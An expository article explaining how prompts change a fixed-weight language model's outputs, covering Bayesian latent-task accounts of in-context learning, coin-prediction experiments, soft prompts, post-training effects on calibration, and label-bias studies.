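# Prompting as conditioning: how a prompt changes what a language model does without changing its weights

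## What a prompt changes in a model whose weights are fixed

A prompt is all the text a language model receives before it starts to write, including the instructions, any worked examples, and the question. The model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Those probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in large models) that training adjusts. Ordinary use does not change the weights. The same network can translate a letter for one person and correct a program for another, and apart from chance, the difference comes entirely from the prompt.

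For most of the history of language processing, researchers got a system to do a new task by training it on examples of that task, which changes the weights. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes how they began to reword the task instead, so that it resembles the text prediction a model already does. To find the emotion in "I missed the bus today", for example, they add "I felt so" and see which word the model predicts next.

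### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model predicts text in pieces called tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) built the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 with byte pair encoding, which merges frequent sequences of characters into single units, so a common word is usually one token and a rare word is split into several. GPT-2 had 50,257 tokens, and at each step it produced an output distribution, a list of probabilities for every token that add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

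Probabilities for single tokens yield a probability for any longer continuation. Write x for the prompt and y for a continuation made of the tokens z₁ to zₙ, and read the upright bar as "given". The chain rule of probability then says:

p(y | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after a question about Egypt, a model gives the token "The" a probability of 0.06. After "The", it gives "capital" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.9, and then "Cairo" 0.95. The probability of "The capital is Cairo" is the product of these, 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.026. This rule is exact, so a network that outputs only next-token probabilities also assigns a probability to every possible text.

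The effect of a prompt can be measured even when the model writes nothing. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compare the log-probability of a fixed response, such as "The capital is Tokyo", with and without the question before it. Across 552 public models, they also changed the prompts by appending "Let's think step by step", repeating the prompt, or doing both. The average change in log-probability from doing both correlated at 0.987 with the sum of the two separate changes. They tested only these two edits, so it is unclear how far this additivity extends.

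### The Egypt example

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, consider the query "Q: Egypt A:". On its own, the query doesn't indicate what the answer should be about. A prompt can supply this through demonstrations, which are worked input-output pairs in the same format, such as Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris. It can also use an instruction, which describes the task in words, such as "Map a country to its capital city". The two prompts share no words except the query, yet a reader would expect Cairo from both.

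The figures below are invented, to show the kind of movement involved.

| Next token | Egypt alone | After three demonstrations | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| The | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Egypt | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| all others together | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The demonstrations in this table establish the answer format as well as the task, because every earlier answer is a bare city name. The instruction constrains the format less, so the model is more likely to answer "The capital is Cairo", which is also correct but begins with a different token.

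Measurements on real models show changes of similar size. Davidson and colleagues tested models on about fifty simple tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and translating single words. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, answered correctly 13% of the time when given only the query. Ten demonstrations raised this to 82%, and an instruction raised it to 77%. The instruction figure is favourable because a larger model wrote many candidate instructions for each task and the researchers kept the five that worked best.

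### Inside the network

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in the way that most later work on their internals assumes. The network first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of a running sum at the token's position, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn (GPT-3 has 96) computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

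The vectors computed along the way are activations. They differ with every prompt, while the weights, which specify how to compute them, do not.

Most of this work happens at each position separately, except for attention. At a given position, an attention head gathers information from earlier positions, weighting some more than others, and adds the result to the running sum. The weighting is an activation, so a head with fixed weights may draw mainly on "Tokyo" in one prompt and on "capital" in another.

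To show what attention contributes, Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". All three Egypt prompts end in the same colon, so this model would return the same distribution for each. In a full transformer, then, whatever the demonstrations or the instruction contribute to "Cairo" must reach the final position through attention heads. Several of the accounts discussed later are theories about what these heads carry to that position.

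### Two senses of conditioning

Researchers often say that prompting "conditions" a model. The word covers two claims of very different strength.

In the weaker sense, conditioning means holding the earlier tokens constant and taking the model's distribution over what follows. Every prompt conditions a model in this sense by definition, even if the prompt is gibberish or the model's weights are still random, because the model outputs a distribution for any prefix. No experiment could show otherwise, and the definition doesn't explain why "Cairo" should become likely.

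In the stronger sense, a prompt gives information about which process produced the text so far, such as a geography quiz, a French lesson or a coin, and the model's predictions shift as that information warrants. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, study a case simple enough to check exactly. They trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, drawing a new coin for each sequence, with every degree of bias equally likely. The best possible predictor for such data is Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads at (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). It gives 1/2 before any flips, and 3/12, or 1/4, after ten flips with two heads. The earlier flips work as a prompt, changing the prediction because they give information about the coin's bias.

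Pretraining gives us a reason to expect this behaviour. It penalises a model more the less probability the model gave to the token that came next. Averaged over many sources, the penalty is smallest for a predictor that infers the source from the text so far and predicts accordingly, which in the ideal case means following Bayes' rule. This argument depends on the network being flexible enough to represent that predictor, training converging on it, and prompts resembling the training data. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models may not fully meet these conditions. So the stronger claim, unlike the weaker one, could be false, or true only for some prompts.

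A soft prompt can condition a model in the weaker sense without doing so in the stronger one. The network's layers operate on vectors, which need not come from real tokens. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors placed before the input and tuned, with the weights frozen, until the model does well on some target. Genewein and colleagues tuned one for a coin with a bias of 0.2, and six tuned vectors worked better than the best sequence of six real flips. Laplace's rule suggests this is because an estimate after six flips must be a multiple of 1/8, and 0.2 lies between 1/8 and 2/8. No coin could have produced the tuned vectors, and part of their effect comes from pushing the activations into states that no sequence of tokens would reach.

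### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is trained only to predict text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says such a model treats an instruction as text to complete, whereas an assistant would carry it out. Post-training creates this difference, usually through further next-token training on instructions paired with good responses, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass some test.

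The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because a model that completes a text opening with an instruction often follows the instruction in doing so. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B reached its 77% this way. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, post-training raised the accuracy of the older Llama-2-7B from 58% to 77% with instructions, but only from 74% to 80% with demonstrations. The base version of OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, already scored 82% with instructions, and post-training added about one point.

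Post-training has a larger effect on what the probabilities mean. For a base model, 0.93 on "Cairo" is an estimate of how often a text like this one continues that way. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether such estimates are reliable measures of confidence in an answer. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, so when confidence was 70%, roughly 70% of the answers were right. The researchers' explanation is that a model that was right only 60% of the time at 70% confidence could reduce its training penalty by lowering those probabilities, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. Reinforcement learning on instructions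 broke the calibration, and rewarding good answers does not create comparable pressure for probabilities to match actual frequencies.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that versions of Llama 2 and OLMo trained on human preferences predicted web pages, scientific papers and news worse than their base models did. They did worse even on chat data similar to what they had been tuned for, and further training on the test domains did not close the gap. On text they had generated, the tuned models gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for base models. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the probability distribution for the first token of a response also grew steadily more peaked during reinforcement learning.

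The new distribution is still built from the old one. Reinforcement learning of this kind normally penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting point, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes it as redistributing probability within what pretraining had made possible. A post-trained model therefore still returns a conditional distribution over continuations, and a prompt can still carry information about the task. But the 0.93 on "Cairo" is now closer to how often this model will answer that way, and it no longer estimates how often people's texts do.

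### From GPT-2 to five accounts

The idea that a prompt could take the place of training became prominent with GPT-2 in 2019. Radford and colleagues argued that a general system should model p(output | input, task), and that the task could simply be part of the text. When they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 produced something like a summary, though by the usual scores it barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the cue, the score fell by 6.4 points. Brown, Mann and colleagues presented GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It answered 64.3% of questions on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with more, all without any change to the weights. They called this kind of improvement in-context learning, and noted in a footnote that the term left open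 whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises patterns from its training.

Five accounts try to explain what a prompt changes in a model whose weights are fixed. Some are compatible, because some concern what the model computes and others the mechanism that computes it. The evidence view, set out in a post for the Stanford AI Lab, is that a prompt helps the model locate a task it already learned in pretraining. A more modest view is that a prompt only biases the model toward answers and skills it already has. According to the task-representation view, attention heads condense the prompt into a vector that represents the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), adding a country-capital vector to GPT-J's activations changed a sentence about Dutch tulips and windmills into one about Amsterdam. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) proposes that demonstrations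 act like a short round of training, altering the output as a temporary change to the weights would. According to the imitation view, a prompt is the opening of a document, which the model continues as its likely author would.

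## The view that a prompt is evidence about which task is meant

Writers rarely state their task, such as listing capitals or reviewing films, so a good predictor has to infer it from the text. Researchers call this unstated task latent. On the evidence view, a prompt changes a model's output by making some latent tasks more plausible and others less so.

### A sum over possible tasks

Write t for a task and p(t) for its prior, the probability of that task before the prompt. The probability of seeing a prompt followed by a particular next token is then a sum over all the tasks that might have produced them:

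p(prompt, next) = Σₜ p(t) × p(prompt | t) × p(next | t, prompt)

Dividing both sides by p(prompt) turns the left side into the output distribution. On the right, Bayes' rule says that p(t) × p(prompt | t) / p(prompt) equals p(t | prompt), the posterior, which is the probability of the task once the prompt is known. The result is

p(next | prompt) = Σₜ p(next | t, prompt) × p(t | prompt)

Each task implies a prediction, and the formula averages these predictions, with more weight on the tasks that fit the prompt.

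The three demonstrations in the Egypt prompt fit the task of naming capitals and the task of naming largest cities equally well. Suppose the capitals task has four times the prior probability of the largest-city task. The demonstrations nearly eliminate tasks such as naming a country's language, which would hardly ever produce "Tokyo", but they don't change the four-to-one ratio. The ambiguity doesn't affect the answer for Egypt, because Cairo is both the capital and the largest city. If the query were Australia, the formula would give Canberra a probability of about 0.8 and Sydney about 0.2. Adding a demonstration that pairs Turkey with Ankara would nearly eliminate the largest-city task, because Turkey's largest city is Istanbul.

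An instruction enters the formula in the same way. "Map a country to its capital city" is more likely to open a text that goes on to name capitals than to open most other texts, so it also concentrates the posterior on one task.

### Why next-token training favours the mixture

The formula follows from the rules of probability alone, and gives no reason to think that a neural network predicts like this. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, provide one. Imagine training as a loop that picks a source t with probability p(t), draws a text x from it, and penalises the network by −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the network gave to the whole text. The average penalty is

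Σₜ p(t) Σₓ p(x | t) × (−log q(x)) = −Σₓ p(x) × log q(x)

where p(x) = Σₜ p(t) × p(x | t) is how often the text occurs across all sources together. The right side no longer mentions individual tasks. It is smallest when q(x) = p(x) for every text, and a network that matches the mixture on whole texts must also match its next-token probabilities, which are those of the formula above.

Suppose a network is trained on a million sequences of flips from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and a million from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. About 8,000 sequences from the first coin and 343,000 from the second will open with three heads. The two coins therefore account for roughly 2% and 98% of the sequences with that opening, which are the probabilities Bayes' rule assigns them. The next flip is heads in about 241,700 of these 351,000 sequences, or 0.689. A network that learns what tends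 to follow three heads will learn 0.689 without being told which coin produced each sequence and without calculating a posterior.

The argument isn't limited to coins. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) applies it to sequences that computer programs generate.

The ideal predictor incurs only a small extra penalty on rare tasks. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives an upper bound of log(1/prior) on the total extra penalty compared with a predictor that knew the source from the start. For a source with a prior of one in a million, the bound is about 20 bits in total, however long the text is. The bound becomes infinite when the prior is zero, which matters for the limits on prompting discussed below.

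A trained network need not do any of this arithmetic explicitly when it reads a prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the process amortised inference, meaning that the network learns the computationally demanding inference rule once, in pretraining, and then reuses it each time it reads a text. The network also picks up assumptions from its training mixture about which tasks are common, so it can be very efficient on familiar kinds of task but fragile on unfamiliar ones.

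### Documents with a hidden concept

Ortega and colleagues wrote about networks trained explicitly on many tasks. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to language-model prompts. The training argument concerns text drawn from the training mixture, but a prompt made of demonstrations doesn't look like ordinary text. The paper's example begins "Albert Einstein was German", continues with "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". Biographies often move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, but they rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so this prompt is very improbable in the training mixture.

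To show that the inference can work despite the mismatch, Xie and colleagues assume that every pretraining document has a hidden concept. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. A prompt is a series of short examples from a single concept, separated by a delimiter such as a line break.

The proof compares the prompt's probability under a wrong concept with its probability under the right one. After n examples, the ratio of the first to the second is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-ratio per example. The tokens inside an example lower r because the right concept predicts them better. The unnatural jump between examples can raise r, but only by a bounded amount. If the tokens lower r by more than that amount for every wrong concept, r ends up below zero and the ratio shrinks exponentially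 as n grows. The wrong concepts' weight in the sum then approaches zero, and the model's top answer becomes the best possible one.

Longer examples help because they contain more evidence for the same number of jumps between examples. The inputs provide evidence as well as the answers. For example, a list of people's names already makes some tasks more likely than others. Some concepts may be too alike to satisfy the condition, but they also make similar predictions. For these, the paper shows that, under further assumptions, the remaining excess error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

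The theorem assumes a model that fits its pretraining distribution exactly, a prompt whose concept occurred in pretraining, and an unlimited number of examples. To test whether real networks behave similarly, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, GINC, with five concepts and 1,000 documents totalling about 10 million tokens. They trained transformers and LSTMs on it. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Both improved when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. When the researchers pretrained a transformer on only one concept, extra examples made no difference. In-context learning also failed after pretraining on random transitions between tokens, so exposure to varied sequences was not enough. It also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from pretraining.

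These ablations are good evidence that a mixture of hidden concepts can produce in-context learning, at least in this artificial language. Other GINC results fit the theory less well. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM had almost the same loss on held-out pretraining text (1.33 and 1.35), yet with 64 examples in the prompt the transformer's accuracy was 81% and the LSTM's was 96%. If both networks approximated the ideal predictor on prompts, their accuracies should be closer. They probably differ because prompts of this kind are so rare in the pretraining text that the loss hardly depends on how a network handles them. Reordering the same four examples also changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some versions of GINC, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar format at first hurt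 accuracy more than the examples helped.

### Prompting a coin predictor

With coins, the ideal predictor is known exactly and every prompt is easy to interpret. Genewein and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer with a single attention layer on coins whose bias (the probability of heads) was uniformly random. After h heads in n flips, these networks should follow Laplace's rule and predict heads with probability (h + 1) / (n + 2). The researchers then tried to adapt each network to a single coin with a bias of 0.2 and, separately, to an equal mixture in which each sequence came from a coin with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8. They scored each method of adaptation by its extra penalty relative to a predictor that knew the coin, summed over up to 200 flips.

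Laplace's rule shows that a prompt for the single coin must move the prediction to 0.2 and keep it there as new flips arrive.

| Prompt | Prediction for heads | After one further head | After one further tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tails | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 19 heads and 79 tails | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.198 |

Three tails are enough to give exactly the right estimate, 0.2, but the next flip moves the estimate away from it. The longer prompt gives the same estimate from far more evidence. In Bayesian terms, both posteriors have a mean of 0.2, but the first is spread widely over possible biases while the second is concentrated near 0.2.

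The six tuned vectors that outperformed every prompt of six real flips were optimal for the single coin in both the transformer and the LSTM. After tuning on sequences of 50 flips, they performed only slightly worse on sequences of 200. The vectors seem to carry much more evidence in six positions than real flips can. Most methods that tuned the weights instead also did very well on the single coin.

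For the mixture, by contrast, no prefix made the network predict optimally. The ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 at first, 0.68 after one head and 0.76 after two, but never more than 0.8, because it allows for only two coins. A Laplace predictor starts out similarly, with 0.67 after one head and 0.75 after two, but it allows for every possible bias, and after ten heads in a row it gives 0.92. Soft prompts helped a little but stayed short of the optimum, even when the researchers lengthened them from 6 vectors to 25. Tuning all the weights succeeded, as did LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network's existing weights. However, such tuning permanently alters the network and can make it worse at predicting other coins.

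The failure comes from the shape of the posterior. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability of a bias b after h heads and k tails is proportional to bʰ × (1 − b)ᵏ. The logarithm of this curve bends downward everywhere, so the curve can have only one peak, and more flips make it narrower. Matching the target mixture requires two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. A prefix of 50 heads and 50 tails gets the average right but makes the predictor almost certain that the coin is fair, although the target mixture contains no fair coin. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) searched for the best prompt of up to 100 real flips for the same mixture and found that using no prompt was best. For a mixture with closer biases, 0.4 and 0.6, the best prompt was 11 heads and 11 tails.

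Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for networks with random weights. In an untrained transformer, the tuned vectors produced nearly ideal predictions on both random coins and the two-coin mixture, although performance fell quickly beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. They had very little effect in an untrained LSTM. An untrained network has no learned prior over coins to update, so the vectors must have worked in the transformer by some other means, such as using computations that random weights happen to provide. A soft prompt's success is therefore weak evidence that a model is inferring a task.

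### Two limits on prompting

The first limit that follows from the Bayesian view is that a prompt may be unable to produce a particular blend of tasks, even if each one was common in pretraining. This is because typical prompts narrow the posterior, often toward a single task. Whether this narrowing happens depends on the prior. If pretraining had used only coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both biases equally likely instead of narrowing the posterior to one.

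Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that a prompt can make match any mixture of coins, because it treats the start of a sequence as a program that specifies the mixture. They call the construction artificial. But an English instruction can also describe a mixture, and pretraining text may include passages in which someone announces a random choice and then makes it. A described mixture might therefore count as one familiar task for a language model, and the limit may be looser than it is for a coin predictor.

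The second limit concerns tasks that are substantially new. If a task has a prior of zero, no evidence can raise its posterior above zero, and the model can only average the predictions of tasks it already has. For example, if a source alternates strictly between heads and tails, a predictor trained only on coins will keep predicting about 0.5 however long the pattern continues, because heads and tails appear equally often. A coin with a bias of 0.2137 isn't substantially new, even if that exact value never came up in training, because the predictions for coins with similar biases are almost the same.

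Whether a task is new to a network also depends on the prior the network has learned, which may be broader than its training set. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports two kinds of predictor in trained models. A memorising predictor behaves as if the training tasks were the only ones possible, while a generalising predictor behaves as if any task from the wider family could occur. Only the generalising predictor could adapt to an unfamiliar task from that family. The prior of the largest language models is unknown, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it may be hard to say what is substantially new to these models. Although the limit is clear in theory, it is difficult to apply to a given task without separate experiments.

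A prompt can also fail because it contains too little information. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. Different severities within the same tenth of the range produce the same report, so even a perfect predictor can do no better than assume the middle of that tenth. More training would not remove this error, though a more detailed prompt might.

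### Why a typical example may not be the best prompt

If a prompt is evidence about which task is meant, the most effective prompt may be the one that best distinguishes the task from the alternatives, rather than a representative sample of it. Wenliang and colleagues show this with a predictor whose pretraining sequences came equally from coins with 0.2 and 0.7 probabilities of heads. The prompt that best makes it predict the 0.7 coin is all heads, although a representative prompt would be about 70% heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 3.5, and each tail divides them by about 2.7. Five heads bring the predicted probability of heads on the next flip to 0.699, whereas three heads and two tails bring it only to 0.629.

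The best prompt can look even stranger when the target is outside the pretraining mixture. If the same predictor should give heads a probability of 0.6 on the next flip, the best prompt of up to ten flips has five heads and five tails, which yields 0.598. When pretraining covers all biases uniformly, the best prompts tend to resemble the target if they are long enough and are used to predict many flips. When the prior leans toward tails, the best prompts contain extra heads to compensate. Under one such prior, the best 20-flip prompt for predicting a long run from a coin with a bias of 0.7 had 15 heads.

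Expert demonstrations can be inefficient prompts for the same reason. Wenliang and colleagues trained networks on the play of simulated gamblers who chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown odds. The gamblers' strategies ranged from random to near-optimal. The researchers prompted each network with eight choices and their outcomes, then had it play 300 rounds on new machines. The best prompts showed a player who explored very little and kept to a machine that paid. Networks earned more with these prompts than with real expert demonstrations, which had to be about four times as long to work equally well. The best prompts depict an easy game, in which one machine is far better than the other, and this seems to make skill easier to recognise.

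This explanation is less certain for the odd prompts that sometimes work on language models. Wenliang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-3 on film reviews and tested which short texts best prepared them to predict positive or negative ones. For GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts for both positive and negative reviews. The best prompts averaged about three words. Finding the top one even half the time took roughly 1,700 reviews, while prompt-optimisation studies commonly use about 200, so some strange prompts in the literature may be accidents of a small sample. They also point out that a user can ask a post-trained model for a sequence with 70% ones, which their coin theory does not cover.

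### How far a trained network is from the ideal

All of these results describe an ideal predictor that real networks only approximate. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the shortcomings of the network from those of the prompt. In their setting, a prompt contains input-output pairs from an unknown function, and the model must predict the function's value at a new input. Under squared error, the average error splits exactly in two:

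total error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains for the ideal predictor given the prompt. Better pretraining can shrink the gap but not the variance, which shrinks only as the prompt supplies more examples.

For a simplified transformer, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the gap falls as the number of pretraining prompts and their length increase together. For the posterior variance, they consider a mixture of several types of function, such as straight lines and curves. If each example favours the true type by some minimum amount on average, the uncertainty about the type shrinks exponentially towards zero as examples are added. The remaining variance is at most the worst-case error of the best method designed for that type alone.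 The first few examples therefore mostly identify the kind of task, and later ones determine the particular function.

Their experiments used the GPT-2 architecture on two types of function for which the ideal answer can be calculated. The gap shrank as the number and length of pretraining prompts increased. After enough pretraining, the network closely tracked the ideal predictor. With about three examples, it often did nearly as well as a predictor told the type of function in advance.

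The theory shows less about language models than the paper's title suggests. The split into two terms holds for any predictor, even an untrained network, whose Bayes gap would be large. The proof that the gap shrinks applies only to a transformer that gives every example equal attention and so ignores their order. Such a transformer cannot show the order effects that Xie and colleagues saw in GINC. The theory also assumes a fixed, finite number of task types and prompts that resemble the pretraining data. When the inputs shift away from that data, the bound on the gap loosens in proportion to the shift. Researchers therefore have to measure directly how closely large language models follow Bayes' rule on ordinary prompts.

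### What the account leaves open about mechanism

The Bayesian account describes which predictions a well-trained network should make, but explains little about how the network computes them. In the coin experiments, the transformer and the LSTM made almost the same predictions after pretraining, although the transformer uses attention and the LSTM uses a running memory.

The theory partly constrains what information a network must keep. A coin predictor needs only two quantities, the number of flips and the proportion of heads. When Genewein and colleagues reduced each network's activations to their two main directions of variation, one direction followed the number of flips and the other the ratio of heads to tails. The activations therefore contained the information that the ideal calculation requires, though this doesn't show how the networks used it.

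*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) proposes a three-step process by which small transformers closely match exact posteriors on two artificial tasks. Early attention sets up a representation of the possible hypotheses, later layers rule out those that conflict with the prompt, and the last layers refine the remaining probabilities. Removing one attention head in the first layer did more damage than removing any other head, which fits the proposal. However, these networks learned problems with a known, limited set of hypotheses, and a language model may represent its possible tasks quite differently, or not as separate hypotheses at all.

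Other explanations of in-context learning can be compatible with this one. If the hidden task is to fit a line to some points, a standard regression method may give the same answer as ideal Bayesian inference, and a network could compute that answer through steps that resemble training on the examples. Genewein and colleagues therefore treat findings that transformers carry out gradient descent or regression within a prompt as descriptions of particular cases, which can be consistent with the Bayesian view.

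## The view that a prompt biases the model toward answers and skills it already has

A more modest view than the evidence view is that the model already has the skills and answers it needs, and a prompt only makes some of them more likely to appear. This view makes no claim about inference. Experiments on outputs support it by showing how much of a prompt's benefit comes from setting the format, the vocabulary and the possible labels. A mathematical argument about attention gives a reason prompts might be unable to do much more.

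### Demonstrations with random labels

If a model learns a task from the demonstrations in its prompt, wrong answers in them should make it much less accurate. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the answer in each demonstration with a random choice from the task's labels, so that an enthusiastic film review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive". They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations per prompt, and six models ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They ran each model with both a direct method, which compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, and a channel method, which compares the probabilities of the input given each label.

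Random labels in the demonstrations lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly every case, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When all the labels were wrong, GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, still kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple choice. Its classification score fell by nearly 10 points but remained higher than with no demonstrations.

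To find where the benefit came from, Min and colleagues changed other parts of the demonstrations.

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the task's own set | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Unrelated sentences as inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
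| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

Random words do little harm to the channel method because the model never has to produce the label. One of the six models was a version of GPT-2 with extra training on prompts full of demonstrations. It kept 95% of the gain in classification even when the prompt paired random sentences with random labels, as long as the layout stayed the same.

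Min and colleagues conclude that the models must already have connected positive reviews with the word "positive" in pretraining. The demonstrations indicate what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to format them. Whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. The models did not learn the mapping from inputs to labels, but they adapted to the task's inputs, labels and format, and their predictions improved.

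Some effects were larger than the averages. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Several of the direct set-ups also did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. Random labels are also a mild test, because with two options they are right half the time. They remove the evidence for the usual mapping without providing evidence for another one. The Bayesian account can accommodate the result, since Xie and colleagues' theory already allows the inputs and the format to identify a familiar task. Consistently inverted labels are a harder test, and *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models fail it.

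### Label bias and its correction

If prompts work partly by making certain labels more likely, they should sometimes favour the wrong label. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Reordering the four reviews alone could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

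"Calibrate Before Use" traces this instability to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt. Similarly, when it answered factual questions after four demonstrations, half of its answers repeated one from the prompt, although this was correct only a quarter of the time. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The third bias was toward words that are common in ordinary text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

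These biases are often a simple shift in the output distribution. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" too much probability for good and bad reviews alike. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold for a positive label from 0.5 to 0.68, accuracy reached 94%. The model could therefore already separate good reviews from bad ones, and the prompt had only shifted its probabilities toward "Positive".

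To estimate the shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the test input with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but after one pair of demonstrations GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input. If a real review receives 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the prediction changes to negative. Zhao and colleagues averaged the content-free probabilities over "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. Average accuracy rose by up to 30 points and varied less from prompt to prompt. They call the method contextual calibration, but it doesn't try to match confidence to accuracy, which is what Nakkiran and colleagues meant by calibration.

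The method assumes that the empty input gives the model no reason to prefer one answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that this assumption fails in tasks that compare two texts. If the task is to judge whether an answer follows from a question and both slots contain "N/A", the two texts match, and the model has a good reason to answer "yes". Dividing by the probability of "yes" then adds a bias where there may have been none.

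### Label words in later models

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six more recent base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to eight billion weights. Random labels again did little harm, but identical labels greatly reduced accuracy. In one task, the models had to label descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models labelled at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 86% with balanced labels, 42% with seven "cat" labels out of eight, and 0% with eight. The results for the smaller models are less clear, since several were not far above 50% even with balanced labels.

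Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models gave these words 42% to 67% of the total probability, and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that the label position works as a list of permitted answers, and that this is inconsistent with the Bayesian account, under which varied nonsense should be uninformative. The second claim is not convincing, because after eight nonsense answers a sensible predictor would assign a high probability to a ninth, whatever the description says. Liu accepts similar reasoning for identical labels, which are strong evidence that the task always has the same answer.

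The same experiments give some direct evidence that the network retains the skill. Liu read a provisional answer from each layer of Llama-3.2-1B by applying the model's final output matrix to that layer's activations. Even when every demonstration was labeled "cat", the correct answer scored higher almost every time in layers 9 to 11, but later layers overrode it. With balanced labels, however, accuracy at the output also fell to 49%, so the late layers discard correct answers under ordinary prompts too. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention activations in three layers with those from a prompt with correct labels. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 that the correct prompt produced.

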